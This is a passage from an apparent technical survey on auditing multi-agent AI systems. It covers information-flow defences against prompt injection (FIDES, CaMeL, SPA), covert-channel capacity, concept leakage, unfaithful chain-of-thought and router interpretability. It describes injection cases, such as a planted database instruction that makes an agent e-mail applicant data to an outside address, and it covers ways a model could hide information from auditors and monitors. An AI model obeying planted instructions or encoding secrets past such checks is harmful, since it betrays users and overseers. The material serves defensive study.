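FIDES is a system from Microsoft that applies such labels to agents. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, designed it mainly to stop prompt injections, which are hostile instructions planted in material that an agent reads. An ordinary program, the planner, sits between the model and the tools. The basic procedure is as follows:

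1. The user's request and the developer's instructions enter the conversation with the label "trusted, public".
2. The model reads the conversation and outputs either a reply or a request for a tool call. This output takes the join of the labels of everything in the conversation, because nobody can tell which parts the model used.
3. Before a requested call runs, the software compares its labels with a policy. If the call breaks the policy, the tool does not run.
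4. If the call passes, the tool runs. Its result takes the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data that the tool may have read.
5. The planner adds the result to the conversation, whose label rises accordingly, and the procedure returns to step 2.

Costa and colleagues give two main policies for step 3. For actions with consequences, such as a payment, both the request and its arguments must be trusted. For messages, every recipient of an argument must be on that argument's list of permitted readers.

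Under this basic procedure, once the agent has read one e-mail from outside, the whole conversation is untrusted and the agent can take no further action with consequences. FIDES avoids this by hiding data from the model. When a tool returns something more restricted than the conversation, the planner stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the conversation's label doesn't change.

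Suppose a user asks the agent to send their three latest e-mails to a colleague. The model requests the e-mails and receives a variable name instead of their text. It then asks to send the colleague a message with that variable as its content, and the planner inserts the real text just before the call. Because the model chose the action and the recipient without reading any e-mail, both are trusted, although the content isn't. The policy can require a trusted recipient and still allow untrusted content.

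When a task requires a decision about the hidden data, the planner can pass a variable to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. For example, to check whether an e-mail contains a meeting request, the planner limits the quarantined model's output to yes or no and passes only that answer to the main model. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which goes directly to the calendar tool.

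Hidden text can still corrupt a value. Costa and colleagues mention an e-mail that instructs the quarantined model to write an empty summary. In the invoice system, a hostile note could not add a second payment to the plan, but it could cause the extraction model to write £48,000 into the file. Preventing this would take a policy that also requires the amount to be trusted, which would block every amount read from a supplier's invoice.

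### What leaks through the choice of tool

The secrecy that FIDES enforces is weaker than noninterference. Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking of this kind can enforce explicit secrecy, which considers one fixed sequence of steps at a time. If g is the combined effect of those steps on the stored data, the requirement is:

d₁ =ₗ d₂ ⟹ g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

The definition requires that the same steps, applied to different secrets, leave the public data the same. Because g is fixed on both sides, the definition leaves out what an observer learns from seeing which steps the agent took.

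Suppose an agent reads the company's secret cash balance and then calls one of two tools, "confirm payment" or "postpone payment". Neither tool takes arguments, and each sends the supplier a standard notice. The notices contain no secret data, so both pass the check on readers. But if the agent postpones only when cash is short, a postponement notice reveals to the supplier that cash is short.

Preventing this would require blocking almost every call with publicly visible effects once an earlier call may have read a secret. Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive, and note that web browsers and the Android tracker TaintDroid also enforce only explicit secrecy. Their proof assumes the model is deterministic and does not cover side channels such as timing.

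The trust policy covers more because it checks the label on the request itself as well as the labels on the arguments. Untrusted text in the conversation therefore cannot trigger a payment. That text can still influence steps that the policy treats as harmless, which in FIDES include further queries to the model and replies to the user.

### How much an interface can carry

When a channel has to stay open, an auditor can still calculate the most information it can carry. A field with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits per call, and n calls carry at most n log₂ k bits. Suppose the extraction model assigns each invoice to one of eight expense categories. Each category carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so 1,000 invoices carry up to 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes, which is enough for a short paragraph. A British sort code and account number together have 14 digits, or about 47 bits, so a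 sender could transmit both in 16 calls if it had agreed on an encoding with the receiver.

The calculation has to include every choice open to the sender. If the extraction model can also leave the category blank, there are nine options, and the limit rises to about 3.2 bits. The timing and order of calls can carry additional information.

A length limit on free text caps how much information it can carry, but the cap is too high to rule out much. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry almost 17 bits, so a 500-token memo can carry about 8,300 bits.

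FIDES can add these differences to its labels. It ranks a yes-or-no answer lowest, then a choice from a list, then free text. A policy may let a yes or no from an untrusted source influence an action, because one bit is too little to hold a hostile instruction. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the version they tested because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need it, so their results don't show how well it works.

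Capacity also measures the amount of information, not its importance. One bit is enough to approve a payment. An amount field that accepts values up to £99,999.99 carries only about 23 bits, but that is enough to change £4,800 to £48,000.

### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions that Kekatos and colleagues also used. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in four settings. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against any of the designs, after Costa and colleagues removed cases they thought the benchmark had misjudged.

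This result depends on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. The zero is therefore good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't show how often a company's labels would be right.

The checks also cost completed tasks. Without any attack, the completion rates were:

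| Set-up | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data recovered some of the loss, and FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the basic agent with checks. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the advantage was 16 points. Some failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names, which a better model would do less often. Other failures were intended, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

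Hiding data from a model can help an auditor work out what influenced its actions. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the model the amounts and dates but hid the subject lines, which outsiders can write. The model judged a large transaction suspicious and changed the password without opening a subject line, so an auditor can rule out the text of the subject lines as a cause.

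FIDES assumes that the user, the model and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. A "trusted" label on a tool call means only that no untrusted data entered the conversation that produced it. A harmful call can therefore pass the trust check if the model misreads the user's request or acts toward a goal the user didn't set. The check on who may read the data depends less on the model, because an argument keeps its label regardless of why the model made the call. But a model could still leak a secret by encoding it in its choice of tools, which explicit secrecy permits.

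### CaMeL and the cost of fixing the plan

In FIDES, the model plans as it goes and sees trusted results. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that fixes the plan before any tool runs. A privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program for the whole task. A quarantined model processes untrusted text while the program runs. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks policies before each tool call.

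Peters-Gill and colleagues call the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs but cannot add a branch. If the program contains "if the total is above £10,000, ask a manager; otherwise pay", a malicious invoice can trigger either branch. It cannot make the program send money to a second account unless the program already contains that step.

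CaMeL's privileged model has to plan for every case in advance. An undefended agent can read a result and take another step if the result calls for one, while CaMeL can follow only the paths in its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how this affects performance on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks in which an orchestrator delegates work to four other agents. Across 112 tasks and five models, running each agent under CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points compared with no defence. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the drop was 13.4 points.

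These tests ran CaMeL without data policies, so the loss comes from fixing the plan in advance and separating the two models. Any loss from restricting which values may enter a call would be additional. One member of the group, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on CaMeL.

### Passing labels between agents and sessions

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and its guarantee does not hold when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. They planted an instruction in the applicant database. The orchestrator got the data from a database agent, had a quarantined model summarise it, and inserted the summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added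 a step that e-mailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

The data lost its label when it crossed from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if it includes a tool that returns untrusted data and the agents can pass results on freely. Some request will then let the untrusted data shape an agent's plan.

Their extension, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction and data. The instruction goes to the receiving agent's privileged model, but the interpreter rejects it if it depends on any tool's output. The data travels separately, keeps its label and stays hidden from that model. On a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench,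 multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks.

Multi-CaMeL can still miss some dependencies, a problem it inherits from CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a program sets a variable to "pay" and changes it to "hold" if an invoice contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the variable keeps its trusted label, even though its value depends on the word being absent from the invoice.

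*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) addresses both this kind of dependency and memory that lasts between requests. In the paper's example, an agent fetches an invoice containing an attacker's bank account on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA stores the invoice with its label and shows Tuesday's planner only a description of what it stored. When the plan retrieves the invoice, the label comes back with it.

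SPA also gives every step inside a branch the label of the branch's condition. If the plan e-mails a director only when an untrusted total exceeds £10,000, the e-mail counts as untrusted even if its text is fixed. The software checks the complete plan before running any of it, and rejects it if any step breaks the policy.

With this stricter tracking, successful attacks on AgentDojo fell from 0.4% to zero, but task completion without attacks fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. These tests used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about stronger models. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their tests barely cover delayed attacks like the one in their invoice example.

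### When labels block useful work

Completion falls because labels only accumulate, so a system that reads outside material soon has little trusted data left. About 53% of SPA's single-request trials stopped at the label check, usually because the plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required more trusted input. Paying invoices involves this same step, because every amount comes from a supplier.

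Someone therefore has to decide when to relax a label. The company could treat an amount as trusted once a manager has approved it or it matches a purchase order. Girrens and Wang suggest labeling fields separately and setting requirements for particular arguments instead of the whole call. Costa and colleagues mention raising a document's label if it passes a prompt injection detector, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee.

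Another approach is to try to identify which data the model actually used. A label records only *possible* influence. The assessment model may have ignored the invoice's payment terms, but its memo still inherits their label. Costa and colleagues describe the permissive method of Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), which looks for the subset of messages that influenced a response, then has the model regenerate the response from that subset alone. If the new response is about as good, it can carry a less restrictive label.

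The second response cannot contain anything taken directly from the excluded messages, because the model did not receive them. A little information can still leak through the choice of subset, which depended on the full set. A method that relaxed the label without regenerating the response would get the label wrong whenever its estimate of what the model had used was wrong.

### Estimating actual influence with NeuroTaint

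*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai et al., 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which estimates influence after the run. It searches the full log, including the model's written reasoning, for routes from untrusted sources to sensitive tool calls. It then tests whether data travelled along each route.

NeuroTaint first compares text. It adds a random code to material from each source and checks whether the code appears in a later call. It also looks for shared sequences of characters and for similar meaning, first across the whole source and then passage by passage. If these tests find nothing, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained nothing relevant. If the model's answer is no, NeuroTaint counts that as evidence that the source influenced the decision.

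That last test resembles replay but is weaker, because the judging model only predicts what the agent would have done. The model also generates its own confidence score, which Cai and colleagues point out isn't a calibrated probability.

NeuroTaint's developers tested it on 400 scenarios they had written. In 200 of them, untrusted data was meant to influence a sensitive call. NeuroTaint found 187 of these flows and raised 16 false alarms. In ten of the 13 misses, repeated paraphrasing or storage in memory had weakened the data's resemblance to its source. Most of the false alarms came from outputs that only shared a topic with the source or repeated information the model had learned in training.

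Cai and colleagues also ran FIDES as a baseline and reported 106 false alarms and 92 misses. The false alarms are expected, since the baseline treated the existence of a route as strong evidence of a flow. The misses are harder to explain, because a tracker that gives each output the labels of its whole context should catch a paraphrase automatically. The baseline raised no alerts on four of the twenty agent frameworks. These results probably reflect how the baseline was set up more than how well label tracking works. Wang and colleagues list both the FIDES and NeuroTaint papers as not yet peer-reviewed.

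An estimate like NeuroTaint's can help an auditor decide which of many possible influences to investigate first. The absence of an alert does not show that there was no influence, because NeuroTaint may have missed it. In the invoice case, the labels leave the total, the payment terms and the note as possible causes. NeuroTaint might rank the note highest, and the auditor could then remove the note and rerun the extraction model several times.

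Even a confirmed influence may not justify the action. Wang and colleagues distinguish data that influences a decision from evidence that supports it. In their example, a false item in an agent's memory causes an action without supporting it. If the auditor found that the note caused the £48,000 payment, that would not show that the company owed that amount.

### Why enforced wiring supports stronger claims

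Suppose an auditor has 10,000 traces in which the assessment model received only four fields: supplier, invoice number, bank account and total. These traces show that the note on the invoice never reached the model directly in those runs. They don't rule out the scaffold attaching the whole invoice in the next run if the extraction fails.

The auditor can say more if an ordinary program builds the assessment model's input and can copy only those four fields into it. The auditor can then inspect the program and rule out a direct route for the note in every run, including future ones. The extraction model could still encode information from the note in the fields it fills in, so the program should also restrict their contents, for example by accepting only suppliers on the company's list. The number of different values the four fields can hold then limits how much information from the note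 can reach the assessment model through them.

Enforcement also lets an auditor confirm noninterference for a black box, which matching pairs of runs can never do. When the components cannot change the wiring, the wiring rules out any differing pair, so the auditor can rely on the structure of the system instead of samples of its behaviour.

FIDES hid untrusted data from the model in the same way with and without its policy checks. Without the checks, 21 attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the model from opening a variable and acting on its contents. Multi-CaMeL prompts each agent to keep tool output out of its instructions to other agents, but the guarantee comes from the interpreter, which rejects any instruction that breaks this rule.

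Such claims hold only if the enforcing program covers every route, including shared files and memory, and its labels are correct. They also don't establish that the permitted data is accurate. The system works only if the total reaches the assessment model, but no label on the structured file can show whether £48,000 is the amount on the invoice.

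## Whether intermediate outputs and routing choices mean what they seem to mean

The trace of the invoice run shows which values the components passed on, but it doesn't prove that those values are what they seem to be. The field called "total" in the structured file may not hold the extraction model's best reading of the invoice, and the reasons for paying given in the memo may not be the basis for the recommendation. The people who designed the system chose the names of its fields and components, and a component may do something other than its name suggests, even in a system that usually gives the right answers.

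An intermediate output is faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the result. Some of the clearest measurements of faithfulness come from small networks made of named modules.

### Modules called "find" and "filter"

A neural module network answers a question by running a short program in which each step is a small neural network. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a pair of photographs, the program is:

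equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The "find" module should locate every dog, and "filter" should keep the black ones. The sentence is true if the number of dogs equals the number of black dogs. The modules' outputs seem to explain the answer, but they may not, because developers usually train these networks on final answers alone. Training therefore rewards a correct "true" or "false" whether or not each module does what its name describes.

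In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked the modules' outputs against human annotations. They used NLVR2, a benchmark of sentences about pairs of photographs, and gave each network the correct program, so any fault had to lie in the modules. An object detector proposed boxes in each photograph, and each module gave every box a probability of belonging to its output. Experts drew the correct boxes for every module on 536 examples. A module selected a box if it gave the box a probability above 0.5, and the selection counted as correct if the box overlapped enough with an expert's box.

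The resulting score, F1, combines the share of a module's boxes that were correct with the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. A perfect score is 1, but the modules could reach at most 0.89 because the detector missed some objects.

| Network | Correct answers | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting by adding up the probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
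| Simple counting module that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with "find" and "filter" trained beforehand | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with each module also limited to its own words | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The network with the most correct answers was the least faithful. Its counting module received the visual features of the boxes as well as the probabilities from "find" and "filter", so it could find and filter the boxes itself. In one example, "find" gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but the count was still correctly three. When the counting module can only add up probabilities, a mistake by "find" makes the count wrong, and training then corrects "find".

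One module could also do the next module's job. If "find[dogs]" selects only black dogs, "filter[black]" has nothing left to remove. This can happen because the language encoder mixes each word with its neighbours, so the representation of "dogs" may already contain "black". In another example, "find[llamas]" selected no llamas, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and none of the llamas was eating. To counter this, Subramanian and colleagues hid the rest of the sentence from each module. They also trained "find" and "filter" beforehand on another dataset with labelled objects.

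With both remedies, the network gave 2.5 percentage points fewer correct answers than the flexible one and reached about half of the attainable faithfulness. The "find" module scored 0.71 when searching for dogs, which are common in the benchmark, but 0.05 when searching for safety pins. An auditor therefore could not rely on a module's average score to judge a single run.

Faithfulness can improve without reducing accuracy. In a second experiment, which used questions about written passages, training some modules on their own intermediate outputs reduced the error in the modules' outputs from 11.2 to 6.5. The score for final answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7.

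These scores measure whether a module's output is what a person would expect from its name, not whether later modules used it. Even if "find" locates every dog, the flexible counting module could still get its count from somewhere else. An auditor can rule that out only if the wiring gives the counting module no other input.

Subramanian and colleagues studied small networks, whereas many current systems connect general models that developers trained separately. A general language model told to copy the total from an invoice will usually do that. The problem could return if the company trained its extraction and assessment models together and rewarded them only for correct payment decisions. The extraction model might learn to write a total of zero whenever an invoice looked fraudulent, because the assessment model would then reject the payment. The decisions would improve, but the "total"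 field would be wrong for those invoices.

### Accurate fields that carry extra information

An accurate field can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest. Researchers have studied this in concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then use them to predict the answer. To identify a bird, for example, one network estimates whether it has a pointed beak, red plumage and so on, and a second network uses those estimates to name the species. The concepts play the same role as the structured file in the invoice system.

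*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues in which a model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The model had only two concepts, "this is a 3" and "this is a 4", and the researchers removed every 3 and 4 from the training and test images. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so the second network should have been right about half the time, but it was right about 69% of the time.

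It could do this because the first network passes on probabilities instead of a plain "false". One image might get 0.03 for "this is a 4" and another 0.01, and these small differences depend on the shape of the digit. If a handwritten 9 tends to look more like a 4 than a 6 does, the second network can learn that a slightly higher score for "4" suggests an odd digit. When Lockhart and colleagues ran their own version, 67.3% of the answers were correct with probabilities and 50.5% were correct after they rounded every probability to 0 or 1.

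This effect is called leakage. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define it as the information that the predicted concepts contain about the answer beyond what the true concepts contain:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the answer, c the true concepts and ĉ the predicted ones. H is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about y once the values after the bar are known. In the digit example, c is the same for every image, and odd and even digits are about equally common, so H(y | c) is about 1 bit. A second network that is right 67.3% of the time leaves at most 0.91 bits of uncertainty about y, so the probabilities must leak at least 0.09 bits per image.

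Rounding removes all the leakage in this example because every rounded concept is simply "false". Lockhart and colleagues conclude that rounding prevents leakage completely. Makonnen and colleagues disagree, citing a finding by Mahinpei and colleagues that some leakage remains even with rounded concepts. This is possible under the definition because a rounded concept can be wrong, and if its errors depend on something relevant to the answer, they carry information too. The zero total for suspicious invoices would be an error of this kind. Rounding still limits how much a field can leak, because it reduces the number of values the field can take.

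To estimate leakage, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. If the second does better, the predicted concepts contain information about the answer that the true concepts don't. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell as they should. They also depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, although true leakage can't be.

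An auditor of the invoice system could use the same method. People would record the true total for a sample of invoices, and the auditor would test whether the extracted total helps predict the payment decision once the true total is known. If it does, the extracted total contains information other than the true total. That information may be only ordinary extraction errors that changed some decisions, so the auditor would have to look at the invoices where the two totals differ.

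Checking the field only for accuracy can miss extra information it carries. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that training rewards each component of the bottleneck for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else, so a component could encode the whole input and still meet the requirement. They added a penalty for information beyond the concept and compared the resulting models with standard ones.

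On MPI3D, a set of robot images, models had to name an object's shape from concepts that didn't determine it. The standard bottleneck model was right 99.9% of the time. With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell to 24.9%, which suggests that most of the original accuracy came from leakage. Two designs that predict from rounded concepts scored 24.2%. The standard model also kept information that the task didn't need, such as position along one axis.

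The penalty was less effective on more varied images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the standard model's bottleneck removed 18.5% of the uncertainty about attributes outside the concept list. The strongest penalty reduced this only to 17.6%, and accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. Yet on both CIFAR-10 and a set of bird photographs, models with and without the penalty predicted the concepts about equally well, so an auditor who tested only those predictions would have seen almost no difference between the models.

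### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are almost never complete. If a list of animal features leaves out scales, a model will have trouble recognising reptiles unless it gets the missing information by another route.

He calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the list lacks and each concept stays in a part of the representation that a person can change without disturbing the rest. Correcting a concept would then still change the answer in the expected way. To encourage this, he trains the model to give the right answer when a person has set every concept to its true value.

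He tested the idea on bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model could use only those concepts, while another also had 500 unlabelled values. The model with the extra values named the right species 73.31% of the time, compared with 47.61% for the concepts-only model. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well and relied on them in similar ways. For each species, they shared an average of 4.31 of their five most heavily weighted inputs. Two copies of the concepts-only model, trained from different random starts, shared 4.45.

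This is a good argument for letting a model use extra information, but the 22 concepts then explain only part of each answer. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this and replies that no model can fully explain its predictions from an incomplete list of concepts. Such a list indeed can't fully explain why a bird belongs to a species. But an auditor usually wants to know what determined the model's answer, and if the model has no leakage, the listed concepts are enough to reproduce that answer.

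If the assessment model needs more than the four fields in the structured file, the company could add a field called "other observations". An auditor could then see from the trace that extra information passed between the models, and read the text that carried it. That is better for the auditor than a "total" field with a second, hidden use, although free text can carry far more information than it appears to.

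### Written reasoning as one more output

Many language models write out reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates this text in the same way as any other output, although it looks like a record of the computation. The text does affect the answer, because it becomes part of the model's input as the model continues. The answer can also depend on information that never appears in the text.

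*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

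The percentages apply to two models from early 2025 and to hints that a model can use without much reasoning. A model that needs many written steps to solve a problem is less able to omit the important ones.

Safety researchers generally think that written reasoning is worth monitoring but can't prove that a system is safe. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by more than 40 of them, sets out this position and warns that changes in how developers train models could make the reasoning less informative. An auditor has a strong reason to investigate if a model writes that it intends to break a rule, but the absence of anything suspicious is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Some providers also return only a summary of the reasoning, so the trace may contain a second model's description instead of the original text.

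An auditor can often check a claim in the reasoning without deciding whether the reasoning is faithful. If the memo claims that the total matches the purchase order, the auditor can compare the two. But even if they match, the model might have recommended payment without the match. An auditor with replay access can test this by changing the purchase order so that the totals differ. If the recommendation stays the same over several reruns while the memo keeps claiming a match, the comparison probably played no part in the recommendation.

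### What a router's choice establishes

The first row of the invoice trace records that the router chose the extraction model. If the software that carried out the choice wrote the entry, the auditor knows which model received the invoice and can look for the error in that model's output. The entry doesn't show why the router chose that model, or whether the model is especially good at reading invoices.

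A router's choice between language models often depends on factors that a reader wouldn't guess from the choice. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) describes routers trained on people's past preferences between answers. They estimate how likely a stronger model is to give a better answer than a cheaper one, and send the request to the stronger model if the estimate is above a threshold. The operator sets the threshold to control costs, so the same invoice could go to the stronger model one week and the cheaper one the next because the budget had changed.

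The estimate may also reflect the topic of a request more than its difficulty. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin tested five routers in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025). One sent coding and mathematics questions to the strongest model even when a simpler one would have been good enough. It also gave weaker models requests meant to get around safety rules. An auditor who assumed that any question logged as going to the strongest model was hard would often have been wrong.

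### Expert specialisation inside a model

Many large language models also contain routers. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. If each expert specialized in a subject such as chemistry or French, as the name suggests, a log of the selected experts would show what kind of work the model was doing. An outside auditor seldom gets such a log, because the selection happens inside a component that appears in the trace only as a black box. Researchers can record the selections in models whose weights are public.

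The selection itself is simple. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, h, called its hidden state. The router multiplies h by a fixed matrix P to get one score per expert, and the experts with the highest scores process the token. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the fact that this operation is linear. For any two tokens, the difference between their scores has an upper limit:

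‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

Tokens with similar hidden states must therefore get similar scores, and usually the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version of this limit. But two very different hidden states can also get the same scores, because the router reduces a long list of numbers to a much shorter one. Researchers therefore can't work out the hidden state from the experts recorded in a log, and they often can't interpret the hidden state either.

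Their measurements across several models fit this account. When different models answered the same mathematics question, the overlap in expert use was about 60%, no higher than for different questions. The experts that a model used while reading a prompt didn't predict the ones it used while answering. In deeper layers, unrelated texts sometimes activated almost the same experts. Context also affected routing. In the first layer of one model, the word "apple" activated similar experts in an everyday sentence and a programming text, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

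Part of the pattern comes from training for efficiency. Developers often add a term to the training objective that rewards the router for using all experts about equally. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show in a simplified model that this pushes the router to ignore what tokens have in common. They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with such a term, but not in Trinity-Mini, which balances its experts by another method. So a token may go to one expert instead of another partly because the router was trained to balance use of the experts.

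Other studies also find that routing corresponds little to subject areas. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that stays much the same across domains, and reviews earlier work in which routing aligned only weakly with the categories people use. *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that each expert has to handle many fine-grained topics, grammatical constructions and patterns of reasoning, because real text contains far more of these than a layer has experts. Those handled by the same expert may or may not be similar enough for a person to recognise a theme.

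Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, are more optimistic. They looked for 58 concepts in 12 models and found that single neurons inside experts corresponded to one concept more often than neurons in ordinary models did. They then used a language model to label hundreds of experts. They argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX documents, rather than broad subjects like biology.

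The two views are partly compatible. An expert that closes brackets would be active in papers on physics, economics and biology, so a study that compared subjects would find the same expert active in each. The evidence about neurons is a best case, because Herbst and colleagues chose the best layer and expert for each concept. It shows that some neurons have a clear meaning, but not that a typical expert has one.

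Even on the optimistic view, a list of selected experts doesn't show which ones contributed. Herbst and colleagues note that a selected expert may output something close to zero and so contribute almost nothing. To find out when an expert was active, they measured what it added to the model's internal state. An auditor would need the same access to the model's internals.

Routing data can still be a useful statistical signal about the input, even when nobody can give each expert a meaningful label. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that routers gave less confident scores to texts whose words had been shuffled or reversed, so low scores may help flag unusual inputs. They also cite security research in which patterns of expert use revealed information about users' queries.

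### Recording the alternatives as well as the choice

A router between components can record more than which option it selected. In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) proposes that a system store a "decision artifact" for each choice, listing the options considered, the result of the policy check on each one, the score of the selected option and the reasons for rejecting the others.

Chernov compared this record with an admission log, which contains one proposed action and the verdict on it. He used policies from Gatekeeper, a public library of rules for Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many computers. Ten of the policies came with one example that complied and one that didn't, and his system chose between the two. He then asked which questions an auditor could answer from each record alone:

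| Question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a compliant alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can the auditor derive the decision again from the record? | Yes | No |

The artifact contained the answers to all six questions, and the log contained the answers to two. Chernov, the sole author, tested his own system with his own questions on ten decisions. The result also follows largely from the design, since an admission controller never receives the alternatives and so can't record them. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what a record should contain than of how well this system would work in practice. The prototype also left out some of what the design calls for, including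 the conditions at the time of the decision.

The last question in the table is the most useful for an auditor. In all ten cases, Chernov could use the recorded scores and policy results to pick the highest-scoring option that had passed, and arrive at the same choice. This confirms that the choice followed from the recorded scores, but not that the scores were sensible. The experiment didn't test the ranking of options, because the Gatekeeper examples have a right answer only for whether an option is allowed.

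How much such a record explains depends on what produced the scores. If an ordinary program ranked the models in the invoice system by price, the record would contain the reason for the choice, and the auditor could check it against the price list. If a neural network produced the scores, the record would show that the extraction model scored 0.81 and the next model 0.64, but not why. The auditor could look for the reason by replaying the routing step with one feature of the invoice changed at a time, such as its length or language.

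## Finding the component that caused a failure

An auditor can find where the extra zero in the £48,000 payment came from by comparing the amount at each hand-off. Suppose the amount is £4,800 on the invoice and £48,000 in the structured file. The extraction model then made the first mistake, but another component may be responsible for the payment if its job was to catch such mistakes. Failure attribution means identifying the component and step responsible for a failed run, and benchmarks for it define "responsible" in two ways.

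### Two definitions of the responsible step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success. Let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the failed run τ with the mistake at step t corrected. The responsible step is the earliest decisive one:

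t* = min { t : Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

The responsible component is the one that acted at t*. The definition leaves the steps before t unchanged and assumes that the later steps adapt correctly.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. They also consider what each component was supposed to do. If a later component is supposed to check for mistakes, the run counts as recoverable until that component misses one.

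The component at fault for a wrong payment can differ between the two definitions. Suppose the assessment model receives a purchase order for £4,800 and instructions to reject any invoice with a different total. The extraction model records the total as £48,000 at step 2, and the assessment model recommends payment at step 3 anyway. Correcting either step would have prevented the wrong payment.

| Design of the system | Earliest correction that rescues the run | Point where failure became inevitable |
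|---|---|---|
| No component checks the total | Extraction model, step 2 | Extraction model, step 2 |
| The assessment model should check it | Extraction model, step 2 | Assessment model, step 3 |

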